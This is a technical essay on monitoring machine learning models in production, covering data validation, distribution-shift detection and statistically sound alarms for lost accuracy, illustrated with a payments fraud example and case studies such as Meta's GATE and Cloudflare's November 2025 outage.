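The approval step is the weak point. After the switch to cents, the suggested change would be to raise the maximum amount, and a busy engineer who had accepted the last twenty suggestions might accept this one too. The schema would then allow the incorrect amounts. The company could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to important inputs such as the amount.

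Even a well-maintained schema misses many problems. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) notes that hand-written checks are useful for catching gross errors, such as negative values in a column that should be positive, but that a model's performance can decline even when every check passes.

### Too many alerts at Meta

Meta already had schema checks of this kind, but corrupted data still harmed its models. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* calls the checks "necessary but not sufficient". In the paper's example, the sound stops working in a new release of the Facebook app. One input to the news feed model records whether the user has muted the sound. This input still has a valid value for every user, but the value no longer reflects what users want.

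Stricter checks at Meta produced so many false alerts that engineers silenced them. The checks sent an alert whenever the share of records with a value for some input fell by more than 30%. Some engineers spent months adjusting the thresholds, and eventually they abandoned the method.

Checking each input separately produces more false alarms as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an alarm goes off when a statistic is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the statistic follows a bell curve, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days. A model with 30 inputs and one such alarm for each would produce a false alarm about every twelve days, which is tolerable. Meta's datasets had at least 20,000 inputs, which would mean at least 54 false alarms a day.

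The paper's own method, GATE, examines one day of data at a time. It reduces each input to six statistics: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share taken by the commonest value, and the distance from the previous day's distribution. It then converts each statistic to a z-score,

z = (today's value – average of the last 7 days) ÷ standard deviation of the last 7 days

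and uses only its size, ignoring the sign. Next it averages these z-scores within groups of inputs that tend to move together. Meta may have dozens of inputs about sound, and after averaging they count as one or two pieces of evidence instead of dozens. A blip in a single input mostly disappears in its group's average. Finally, GATE compares the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days on which nothing was wrong, and raises an alert if even these are far away. This last step helps with weekends and holidays, because a Sunday can be compared with other Sundays.

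Meta judged the alerts by precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, and recall is the share of real problems that produce an alert. A method that always raises an alert has perfect recall, so the researchers set each method to catch 90% of the problems and compared precision. On two Instagram datasets, GATE's precision was 2.9 and 1.3 times that of an earlier method, or 2.1 times on average. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports the same average.

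The smaller gain in the second dataset is less of a concern because between 44% and 59% of days were bad, depending on how severe a problem had to be to count. An alarm that went off every day would have been right about half the time, so precision could hardly have tripled. The small size of the test is a more serious weakness. Each dataset covered about a month, and at the strictest setting only 17% of days in the first one, or about five days, were bad. One more mistake could have changed the result noticeably.

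GATE also helped with diagnosis. Engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in one model's performance, and most of its more than 10,000 inputs were unusual in some way. The group GATE ranked as most anomalous was full of inputs about audio, which pointed to a fault with the sound.

The payments company probably shouldn't copy GATE. The GATE paper suggests a simpler method for models with few inputs. GATE also requires a record of which earlier days were bad. Instagram can get that quickly from what its users click on, but the payments company waits 45 days for disputes.

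### Writing checks from the code that uses the data

GATE identifies data that look unusual, but whether unusual data cause harm depends on the program that receives them. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) uses a language model to read that program and write checks suited to it. In the paper's illustrative example, a travel company trains a model on its bookings, and the code divides revenue by its standard deviation. If every booking in a batch has the same revenue, the standard deviation is zero and the training program crashes. The need to check for this is obvious from the code, but nothing in a sample of normal bookings would suggest it.

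The researchers tested the idea on 60 programs, giving each one 25 batches of data with deliberate errors. The programs could cope with the error in 827 of the 1,500 cases, but not in the other 673. The table compares two versions of PrismaDV with the checks that TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ suggest automatically. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Tool | False alarms (of 827) | Bad batches missed (of 673) | Precision | Recall |
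|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 113 | 45% | 83% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 | 217 | 49% | 68% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 | 77% | 55% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 | 66% | 79% |

Rejecting every batch would have given a precision of 45%, so Deequ's alerts gave practically no information about which batches would do harm. This evaluation is a little unfair to Deequ and to Google's tool, because engineers are supposed to edit the tools' suggestions before using them, but it does show how the tools perform when the suggestions are left unedited.

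PrismaDV scores higher with GPT-5 than with Gemini on the researchers' overall measure, but the GPT-5 version missed almost half of the bad batches. The Gemini version raised 164 more false alarms and missed 165 fewer bad batches, so it is the better choice whenever a missed bad batch does more harm than a false alarm. That is usually the case for a fraud model, because a false alarm takes up an engineer's morning, while a bad batch can spoil the next model.

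These results come from a test in which language models wrote the programs and researchers planted the errors. Every batch contained an error of some kind, so the figures don't measure how often the tools would reject clean data. Better evidence is scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in production.

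### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

Companies expect mistakes in data from users and suppliers but are less suspicious of files their own software produces. One such file caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025).

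One of the models on Cloudflare's network scores each request for signs that it comes from a bot. A feature file lists the model's inputs. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network so that the model could keep up with changes in bots' behaviour.

Cloudflare (2025) published an account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to let users see the details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file looked up columns by table name without specifying a database. It had previously found each column once, but after the change it also found the copies in the underlying tables, so the file filled with duplicates.

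The software that read the file set aside memory in advance for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles requests. The new version, FL2, couldn't handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version, FL, kept running and showed no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing.

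The first errors reached customers at 11:28 and an automatic test detected them at 11:31, but the engineers needed another two hours to be confident of the cause. They had been updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored an earlier one. The last affected services recovered at 17:06.

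The limit of 200 was a form of input validation, and it correctly stopped a bad file, but FL2's programmers had not planned what the software should do after rejecting it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, concludes that the software should have fallen back on validated defaults. The bot scores would have been less up to date, but traffic would have kept flowing.

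The same plan explains how a bad feature file could reach Cloudflare's whole network. New software had to pass through several stages, beginning with the employees' own traffic. Cloudflare handled the feature file as configuration, and configuration changes skipped these stages and reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare had also written the code that read the file on the assumption that it would always be valid, presumably because the company's own database produced it. After the outage, Cloudflare promised to check such files as carefully as it checks user input.

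In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished changing its systems to reject any file they can't read and keep using the previous one. A new internal rule also requires every service to check that its dependencies are in the expected state.

This is an improvement, but refusing unreadable files isn't enough. If the duplicates had brought the total to 150, the file would have been under the limit and readable, and the model might have run on it with unpredictable results. Checking that each feature appears only once, and that the number of features is within five of the number in the previous file, would cover this case. The payments company should have similar checks for any list its own database generates, such as a nightly list of high-risk merchants.

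### Free text and other well-formed mistakes

A schema works best when data arrive in separate fields with clear meanings. Suppose the payments company also uses a language model to sort cardholders' messages disputing payments. A program can check that a message isn't empty, has readable characters, isn't too long for the model and is in a language the model handles. But it can't set a range for what the message means, so "I made this payment" and "I never made this payment" would both pass.

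Teams that use language models often add guardrails that block or mask unwanted content, such as abuse, personal data or hidden instructions to the model. Some guardrails search for fixed patterns. Others use a second model to judge the content, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong. About 300 frauds a day get past the payments company's model. If each victim sends a message and the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of these messages, six people a day can't report a fraud, and the company loses six labels. Good measurements of such error rates are hard to find. According to Naveed and colleagues, most of the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from outside the academic literature, including vendors' claims.

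The same model can also give different answers to the same valid text depending on how the company runs the model, and checking the text would not reveal this problem. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proposes tests that hold the model and the text fixed and compare the results across serving configurations. The tests include one deliberately vulnerable configuration to confirm that they can detect a difference. They exclude any configuration in which the model gives the same answer to everything, because such a model would appear perfectly consistent. The payments company could run a similar comparison on a few thousand saved messages whenever it changes its serving software.

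Well-formed numbers can still be misleading. After the change in fraud tactics, the fraudsters' small purchases all correctly meet the schema because the data are accurate, but the likelihood that such a payment is fraudulent has changed.

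## Detecting that the data have changed

The fraudsters' move to small purchases is a distribution shift (often called drift), a difference between the statistics of a model's training data and those of the data it receives once deployed. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error beyond a tolerance the company has set. The payments company has to wait 45 days to measure the model's error, so it would like to detect harmful shifts from the payments alone. Statistical tests can reveal many changes within a day, but many of these are harmless, and the tests can miss the move to small purchases entirely.

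### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the model's inputs for one payment and Y for the correct label, fraudulent or honest. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) is the share of payments that are fraudulent, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a payment with particular inputs is fraudulent. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, starts from two ways of writing the same joint distribution:

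P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't. If a furniture chain signs up with the payments company, large purchases become more common, but a $2,000 purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) doesn't. Suppose thieves steal a batch of card numbers and fraud doubles to 2,000 payments a day, but fraudulent payments look the same as before. The model's scores are now too low. If a score of 0.20 used to be accurate, it meant odds of 1 to 4. The odds have doubled to 2 to 4, so the true probability is now 0.33.

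In a concept shift, P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the inputs, changes. Suppose 400,000 of a million daily payments are under $20, and 100 of those are fraudulent. Fraudsters then move 300 of their daily frauds from large purchases to small ones. The probability that a small payment is fraudulent rises from 0.025% to 0.1%, but the share of payments under $20 only rises from 40% to 40.03%, so P(X) barely changes.

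Some covariate shifts should worry the company more than others. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates shifts that concentrate on part of the familiar data from shifts that introduce new kinds of input. The furniture chain causes the first type, because it brings more purchases like those in the training data. If the company starts accepting payments from Ireland, which is the second type, the model has to score payments unlike any it was trained on, and its scores may be little better than guesses.

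### Four ways to compare old and new payments

Banks have long compared a current set of data with a reference set, such as the training data, using the population stability index (PSI). The index sorts the values of one input into bins. If q is a bin's share of the reference set and p its share of the current set, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (p – q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here is an example for payment amounts.

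| Amount | Training data | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 40% | 50% | 0.022 |
| $20 to $100 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Over $100 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |

The total is 0.043. By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to a textbook on credit scoring. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. Under either version, 0.043 means no substantial change, even though the median payment has halved from $40 to $20. The limits are conventions, and *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss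 real shifts. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two sets.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of reference values at or below x, written F(x), with the same share in the current set, G(x). The test statistic is the largest gap:

D = maximum over x of |F(x) – G(x)|

In the example, the gap is 0.10 at $20 and 0.05 at $100, so D is at least 0.10. The test then calculates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ by that much. DataEval warns that the KS test is less sensitive to changes in the tails, which is a drawback for a company that cares about rare, very large payments.

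Both methods examine one input at a time. They would miss a change in which large purchases start coming from new accounts instead of old ones, if the overall mix of amounts and account ages stayed the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a measure of similarity called a kernel, commonly

k(x, y) = exp(–‖x – y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where ‖x – y‖ is the distance between two records and σ sets the scale. Identical records score 1 and very different ones score almost 0. Then

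MMD² = average k within the old set + average k within the new set – 2 × average k between the sets

If the sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD is close to zero. To judge whether a result is unusually large, the program combines all the records, splits them at random into two new sets hundreds of times, and compares the original MMD with the MMD from each split. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 payments involve about two million pairs, and two samples of a million involve about two trillion.

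The last method trains a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell old records from new ones. The team trains it on half the records and tests it on the rest. If the data have not shifted, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test records, an accuracy above about 53% is significant at the 5% level. The team must leave out the date, or the classifier will separate the sets perfectly. The advantage of this method is that engineers can look at the payments the classifier most confidently labels as new, which often reveals what has changed.

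### Comparisons of the detectors

The best-known comparison of detectors is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The researchers simulated ten shifts in two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. Some shifts added noise to the images, some rotated or moved them, and some removed a tenth, half or all of the examples of one digit or object. The researchers also varied how many images were affected and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 new images.

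Thousands of pixels are awkward to test directly, so most of the methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method ran a KS test on the probability that the image classifier gave to each category. A company with a deployed model already has these probabilities. This method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The domain classifier detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000. The researchers were surprised that separate tests on each number did about as well as MMD.

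The percentages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose. With 100 images, the best method caught 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. The detectors also found a shift that the researchers had not introduced. Images of the digit 6 differ slightly in slant and shape between the standard collection's training and test sets, although researchers had generally treated the split as random. The difference did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

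In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) studied false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs and no shift, using a PSI limit of 0.2. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on an average of 0.4 days with 250.

Much of this is expected in theory, because the average PSI for unchanged data is roughly (number of bins – 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bins, 50 new records and a very large reference set, that is 0.18 for each input, almost at the limit before anything has changed. With a million records in each set it is 0.00002, so a limit of 0.1 misses changes thousands of times larger than chance would produce. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) also criticizes banks' use of the PSI because it triggers too often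 in small samples and too rarely in large ones, and proposes limits that depend on sample size.

Singh also shifted one input, age, by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, while MMD hardly ever detected it. MMD probably missed it because it measures distance across all 14 inputs and only one had changed, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with those of Rabanser and colleagues. Singh's false alarm figures for the KS test are harder to believe. A single test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports at most 0.4 with 14 inputs.

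### False alarms from scale and from many tests

At the 5% level, the KS test declares a shift when

D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

The gap has to exceed 0.19 when each sample has 100 payments, but only 0.0019 when each has a million. Suppose the share of payments under $20 rises from 40% to 40.4% because a rainy day keeps people out of restaurants. That gap of 0.004 would arise by chance about once in four million comparisons, so the test finds a highly significant shift even though the change doesn't matter to the company. The fraudsters' move to small purchases produces a gap of only 0.0003, which the same test misses.

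A significance test answers the question of whether two distributions differ at all, and in a business with a million customers a day they always do. The company should ask whether they differ enough to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest an effect size, which doesn't depend on sample size:

Γ = sum over all bins of q × |p – q| ÷ √(q(1 – q))

They treat a Γ above 0.1 as practically significant. In their example, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. If nothing had changed, a KS test would find a gap at least this large only 0.15% of the time, yet Γ is just 0.01. For the payment amounts in the table above, Γ is 0.147, so this rule would raise an alarm where the PSI would not, though neither limit is based on how many frauds the model misses.

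The company could also limit the sample size. With about 1,500 payments in each sample, the KS test can detect gaps of 0.05 or more, although it will miss some gaps of exactly that size. One of DataEval's tests has a similar cap and counts no more than 75 records, however many it receives.

False alarms also increase with the number of inputs, as they do for input checks. If a model has 200 inputs and none of them has changed, daily tests at the 5% level produce about 10 false alarms a day (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is about 1 in 28,000.

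The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 inputs, the threshold for each becomes 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to at most 5%, which could still mean 18 false alarms a year. The correction also makes real shifts harder to detect.

| Payments in each sample | Gap needed, one input | Gap needed, 200 inputs with Bonferroni |
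|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0030 |

With 1,000 payments, the company would now usually miss a shift that produced a gap of 0.08. It would need samples about 2.4 times as large to regain its old sensitivity, which is easy for a payments company but may be impossible for a small hospital.

A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the inputs flagged. The usual procedure ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00025, the second with 0.0005, the tenth with 0.0025, and so on. It flags every input up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. When a shift affects many inputs at once, this finds more of them than Bonferroni does but also raises a few more false alarms. That makes it suitable for finding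 out which inputs changed, though Bonferroni is better for an alarm that wakes someone at night.

Neither correction helps when an alert is accurate but useless. Shankar and Parameswaran ask what an engineer should do after learning that a few of a thousand inputs have shifted significantly, without knowing whether the model's accuracy has dropped.

### Choosing what to compare with

If the company compares current payments with the training data, it will notice slow changes, because they accumulate, but it will also get an alarm every December. If it compares each week with the week before, December causes fewer alarms, but slow changes can go unnoticed. Suppose the share of payments under $20 rises by half a percentage point a week. The weekly comparison only ever shows that half-point difference, even after 20 weeks, when the share is 10 percentage points higher than in the training data.

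Seasonal changes are real shifts, so no significance test will filter them out. In an example from Shankar and Parameswaran, taxi journeys in New York cluster around Times Square on New Year's Eve, but the kind of journey that earns a good tip stays the same. The company can compare a Saturday with earlier Saturdays, as Meta's GATE does, and this December with last December. It can also record how much ordinary Saturdays usually differ from one another and raise an alarm only when a difference is well outside that range. This is more realistic than a standard test, which accounts for random sampling but not for weather, paydays or football matches. The company probably needs two comparisons, one with the training data to catch slow changes and one with similar recent days to catch sudden ones.

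Organizations with less data face a harder choice between comparing fewer samples and waiting longer to collect enough. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. To look for changes over time, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. When patient numbers dropped at the start of the pandemic, they had to lengthen the periods to get enough images, which delays detection when conditions are changing fastest.

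In a separate experiment, researchers added male patients to the new sample. With 500 images in each sample, they couldn't detect the change even when the added men made up half of the new sample. With 4,000 images in each, they detected it when the added men made up 40%. A 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took a 30% addition of patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

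### Images and text

A picture or a message has no obvious list of inputs to test, so engineers use an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A neural network calculates these so that similar items get similar numbers. Kore and colleagues turned each X-ray into 512 numbers, added the diagnostic model's 14 outputs, and applied MMD to the combined list. The payments company could do the same with messages from cardholders who dispute payments, using a language model to produce the embeddings.

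An embedding records far more than the model's task requires, so the alarm can look the same whether a change is harmless or harmful. If a new version of the company's app adds "Sent from my phone" to every message, all the embeddings move, but the disputed payment is just as easy to identify. The embeddings also move if customers start describing a new scam involving fake parcel fees, and the model may then sort the messages wrongly.

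Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that a model's embeddings can change without affecting its outputs, using two public models that look for disease in chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into an embedding h, a list of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes the outputs, z = Wh + b. If a change v satisfies Wv = 0, adding v to h leaves every output the same. In these models, 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions in which h can move have this property. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor on the embeddings raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor on five of the model's outputs raised none.

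When researchers altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, the embedding monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. The alterations were artificial, and both models fell below the researchers' own minimum standard for performance on the unaltered images. But two other models, which met a somewhat lower standard, gave the same result for changes that do not affect the outputs.

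The company should monitor the embeddings as well as the outputs. DataEval points out that monitoring a model's confidence will miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. For example, if a fraud model confidently approved small fraudulent purchases, its scores would look normal. If only the embeddings have changed, the engineers can investigate the next morning.

### Whether alarms coincide with lost accuracy

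Good field evidence on detecting changes in data comes almost entirely from hospitals, and it is mixed. Kore and colleagues found that their detector raised a delayed alarm during the first wave of COVID-19. The shift was obvious to any radiologist, but it wasn't harmful as measured by the diagnostic model's AUROC, which stayed about the same. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it.

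That reassurance is limited because the measure was an average over 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. A program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected its accuracy too. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospitals, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict deaths within two weeks among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The data shifts they detected generally came with worse performance. For example, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test,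 the detector found no shift. The researchers mostly tested changes they already had reason to worry about, so their results provide little evidence about how often an unexpected alarm is worth acting on.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, also found a link between changes in the data and model performance. They grouped the years from 2008 to 2019 at a Boston hospital by how similar the data were, without using any model, and separately by how well models trained in one year worked in another. The two groupings matched to a statistically significant degree. But both reflected the hospital's switch to a new system of diagnosis codes, so this is close to evidence from a single event. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, drift alarms and lower accuracy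 appeared together when researchers deliberately switched to X-rays from another manufacturer's machines or from patients of other ages.

Large, abrupt changes in how an organization records its data seem to cause both alarms and errors. The effects of gradual or natural changes are less predictable. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which drift raised models' error only marginally on real datasets, but more on synthetic ones.

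Their own experiments show why a company shouldn't let every alarm trigger retraining. The experiments used 500 short streams of data for each of four synthetic problems, with one sudden change in each stream, and reset the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. More false alarms went with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of problem, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. Resetting helped when the change was severe. When the change was mild, resetting after even a correct alarm could leave the model performing worse than if it had kept learning, because the reset discarded knowledge that was still valid. A company with months of stored payments would lose less by retraining, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

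None of these studies concerns payments. Changes in the data are probably harder to detect in fraud than in medicine, because fraudsters deliberately imitate ordinary customers.

### What an operator can conclude from an alarm

Suppose harmful shifts begin four times a year at the payments company and the monitor catches three of them. A 5% chance of a false alarm each day adds about 18 false alarms a year. Only three of the 21 alarms, or one in seven, are for a harmful shift, and alarms for real but harmless shifts, such as the one involving the furniture chain, would lower that fraction further. An alarm alone is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but not to withdraw it.

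The operator should first rule out a fault in the pipeline, since a supplier's switch to cents also looks like a shift. If the data are correct, the operator should then find out which inputs and merchants account for the change. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining labels for the records that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model on those. At the payments company, staff would investigate perhaps a few hundred of the payments least like the old ones. If the model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful, though its error on all payments will be lower because these are extreme cases.

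An alarm can also show that the company's accuracy measurements are out of date, a use Kore and colleagues emphasize. Suppose staff investigate 100 refused payments a week, 90 domestic and 10 foreign, because that was once the normal mix. If 30% of domestic refusals and 60% of foreign ones are mistakes, the sample gives an error rate of 33%. If foreign payments grew to half of all refusals, the true rate would be 45%, but a sample with the old proportions would still give 33%. An alarm about the mix of countries would prompt staff to change the sample.

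The absence of an alarm does not show that the data are unchanged. When 300 frauds a day moved to small purchases, the mix of payments changed by 0.03 percentage points, less than a sixth of what a KS test on two million payments can detect. A more sensitive test would raise an alarm every day for other reasons. To find a shift like this one, the company needs to know which payments were fraudulent.

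## Detecting that the model has become less accurate

To find out whether its model is getting worse, the payments company has to compare the model's decisions with the correct answers, which come from disputes and arrive about 45 days late. It can wait for those answers, pay to learn some of them sooner, or try to estimate the model's accuracy without them.

### Harmful shifts and late labels

Statisticians call a model's average loss its risk. For the fraud model, let the loss be 1 for each fraud it misses and 0 for each fraud it catches. The risk is then the share of fraud missed, normally 0.30. A shift is harmful if

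risk now > risk before + tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.05, the company wants an alarm if the model starts to miss more than 35% of fraud, but not if a furniture chain signs up and the miss rate stays within that limit.

How different the data look is a poor guide to how much the change harms a model. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then altered the images, for example by drawing a zigzag across them or moving the digit to a different place. Only moving the digit consistently harmed the network's performance, though it is arguably the change that bothers a human reader least.

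Late labels make a drop in accuracy hard to see, even when some labels arrive early. Suppose a model catches 700 of one day's 1,000 card frauds. The company soon knows about these because staff ask cardholders about refused payments. It learns of the other 300 only through disputes, and 60% of those arrive within ten days. After ten days, the company knows of 180 missed frauds, so the miss rate appears to be 180 ÷ 880, or 20%. If the model gets worse and misses 400, the company knows of 240 after ten days, and the rate appears to be 240 ÷ 840, or 29%. An engineer who compared this with the usual final rate of 30% would think the model was doing slightly better than before.

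The company can avoid that mistake by comparing ten-day-old figures only with other ten-day-old figures, in this case 29% with 20%. The comparison is fair as long as cardholders report fraud as quickly as they used to.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose an online gift-card shop sends the company 200 payments a day and the model refuses every payment over $500. At first, 40 of the 200 are that large. One month, the number rises to 100 a day, while the total stays the same. This could be a covariate shift, in which large payments are as likely to be fraudulent as before, or a label shift, in which there is more fraud but it looks the same as before. The table shows both cases.

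| | Before | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over $500 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent payments over $500 | 32 | 80 | 96 |
| Fraudulent payments under $500 | 8 | 5 | 24 |
| Frauds missed | 8 | 5 | 24 |
| Honest payments refused | 8 | 20 | 4 |

The company sees the same 200 payments in both cases, so a program that uses only the payments must give the same estimate for both, and it can't be right both times. An estimate of five missed frauds a day would be correct in the first case and far too low in the second.

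Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it is impossible to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption about how the data shifted, even with complete knowledge of the old data and the distribution of the new inputs. The assumption has to be strong enough to determine P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the inputs, in the new data. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, and each assumption leads to a formula for the new accuracy, but the formula for one gives wrong answers when the other is true.

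Estimates made without labels can still be useful, but the result means that anyone who uses one should know which assumption it relies on and have some reason to believe that assumption.

### Checking again and again

Labels remove the need for that assumption, but testing them repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the company tests every week, at the 5% level, whether the miss rate has gone up. If each test uses only that week's labels and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 – 0.95⁵², or 93%. Adding each week's labels to the earlier ones helps, because successive tests then share most of their data. But the chance of a false alarm still rises to about 14% after five equally spaced tests and 19% after ten, and a company that kept testing forever would be certain to get one eventually. The 5% rate applies only to a single test with a sample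 size chosen in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem on simulated data with a constant average. They used an ordinary lower confidence bound, which should be above the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they computed it only once, but as they recomputed it with incoming data, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true average at some point quickly passed 10%.

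One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests, as the Bonferroni correction does for many inputs. If the first test gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets only 0.005%, and almost nothing can trigger it. Other divisions are less extreme, but all of them ignore the fact that the tests share data, which makes them too cautious.

An anytime-valid method instead gives a guarantee that covers every moment at once. The easiest way to understand it is as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model misses more than 35% of fraud. For each fraud the model misses, the gambler's money grows by 13%, and for each one it catches, the money shrinks by 7%. If the true miss rate is exactly 35%, the bet is fair:

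0.35 × 1.13 + 0.65 × 0.93 = 1

If the bets are fair, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long they play. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. If the miss rate is below 35%, the gambler does even worse. The company can check the gambler's money after every fraud and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the model misses 40% of fraud, the money grows by about 0.5% per fraud on average and typically reaches $20 after about 560 frauds.

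A program can run such bets against every possible miss rate and discard the rates that the data rule out. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a range that the program updates with each label and that has a high probability of containing the true rate at every update.

### An alarm rule with a guarantee

The bet above takes it for granted that the old miss rate was exactly 30%, but the company only estimated that rate from held-back data. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows for uncertainty about both the old rate and the new one. It raises an alarm when

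L > U + tolerance

where U is an upper confidence bound on the old risk and L is an anytime-valid lower bound on the new risk. If U has a 5% chance of being too low and L has a 5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. The loss has to have a maximum and a minimum, but the method needs no assumption about what kind of shift occurs.

Suppose the company tested its model on 10,000 held-back frauds and it missed 3,000. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

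U = 0.30 + √(ln 20 ÷ 20,000) = 0.312

With the tolerance of 0.05, the alarm limit is 0.362. For the new data, the simplest of the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas review, with the size of the bet held constant, is

L = observed miss rate – (ln 20 ÷ λt + λ ÷ 8)

where t is the number of new frauds checked and λ is the size of the bet, which the company must choose beforehand. With λ = 0.12, the part in brackets is about 25/t + 0.015. If the model now misses 40% of fraud, the monitor produces these results.

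| New frauds checked | Missed | Observed miss rate | L | Alarm (L above 0.362)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.260 | No |
| 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.335 | No |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.360 | No |
| 1,200 | 480 | 0.40 | 0.364 | Yes |

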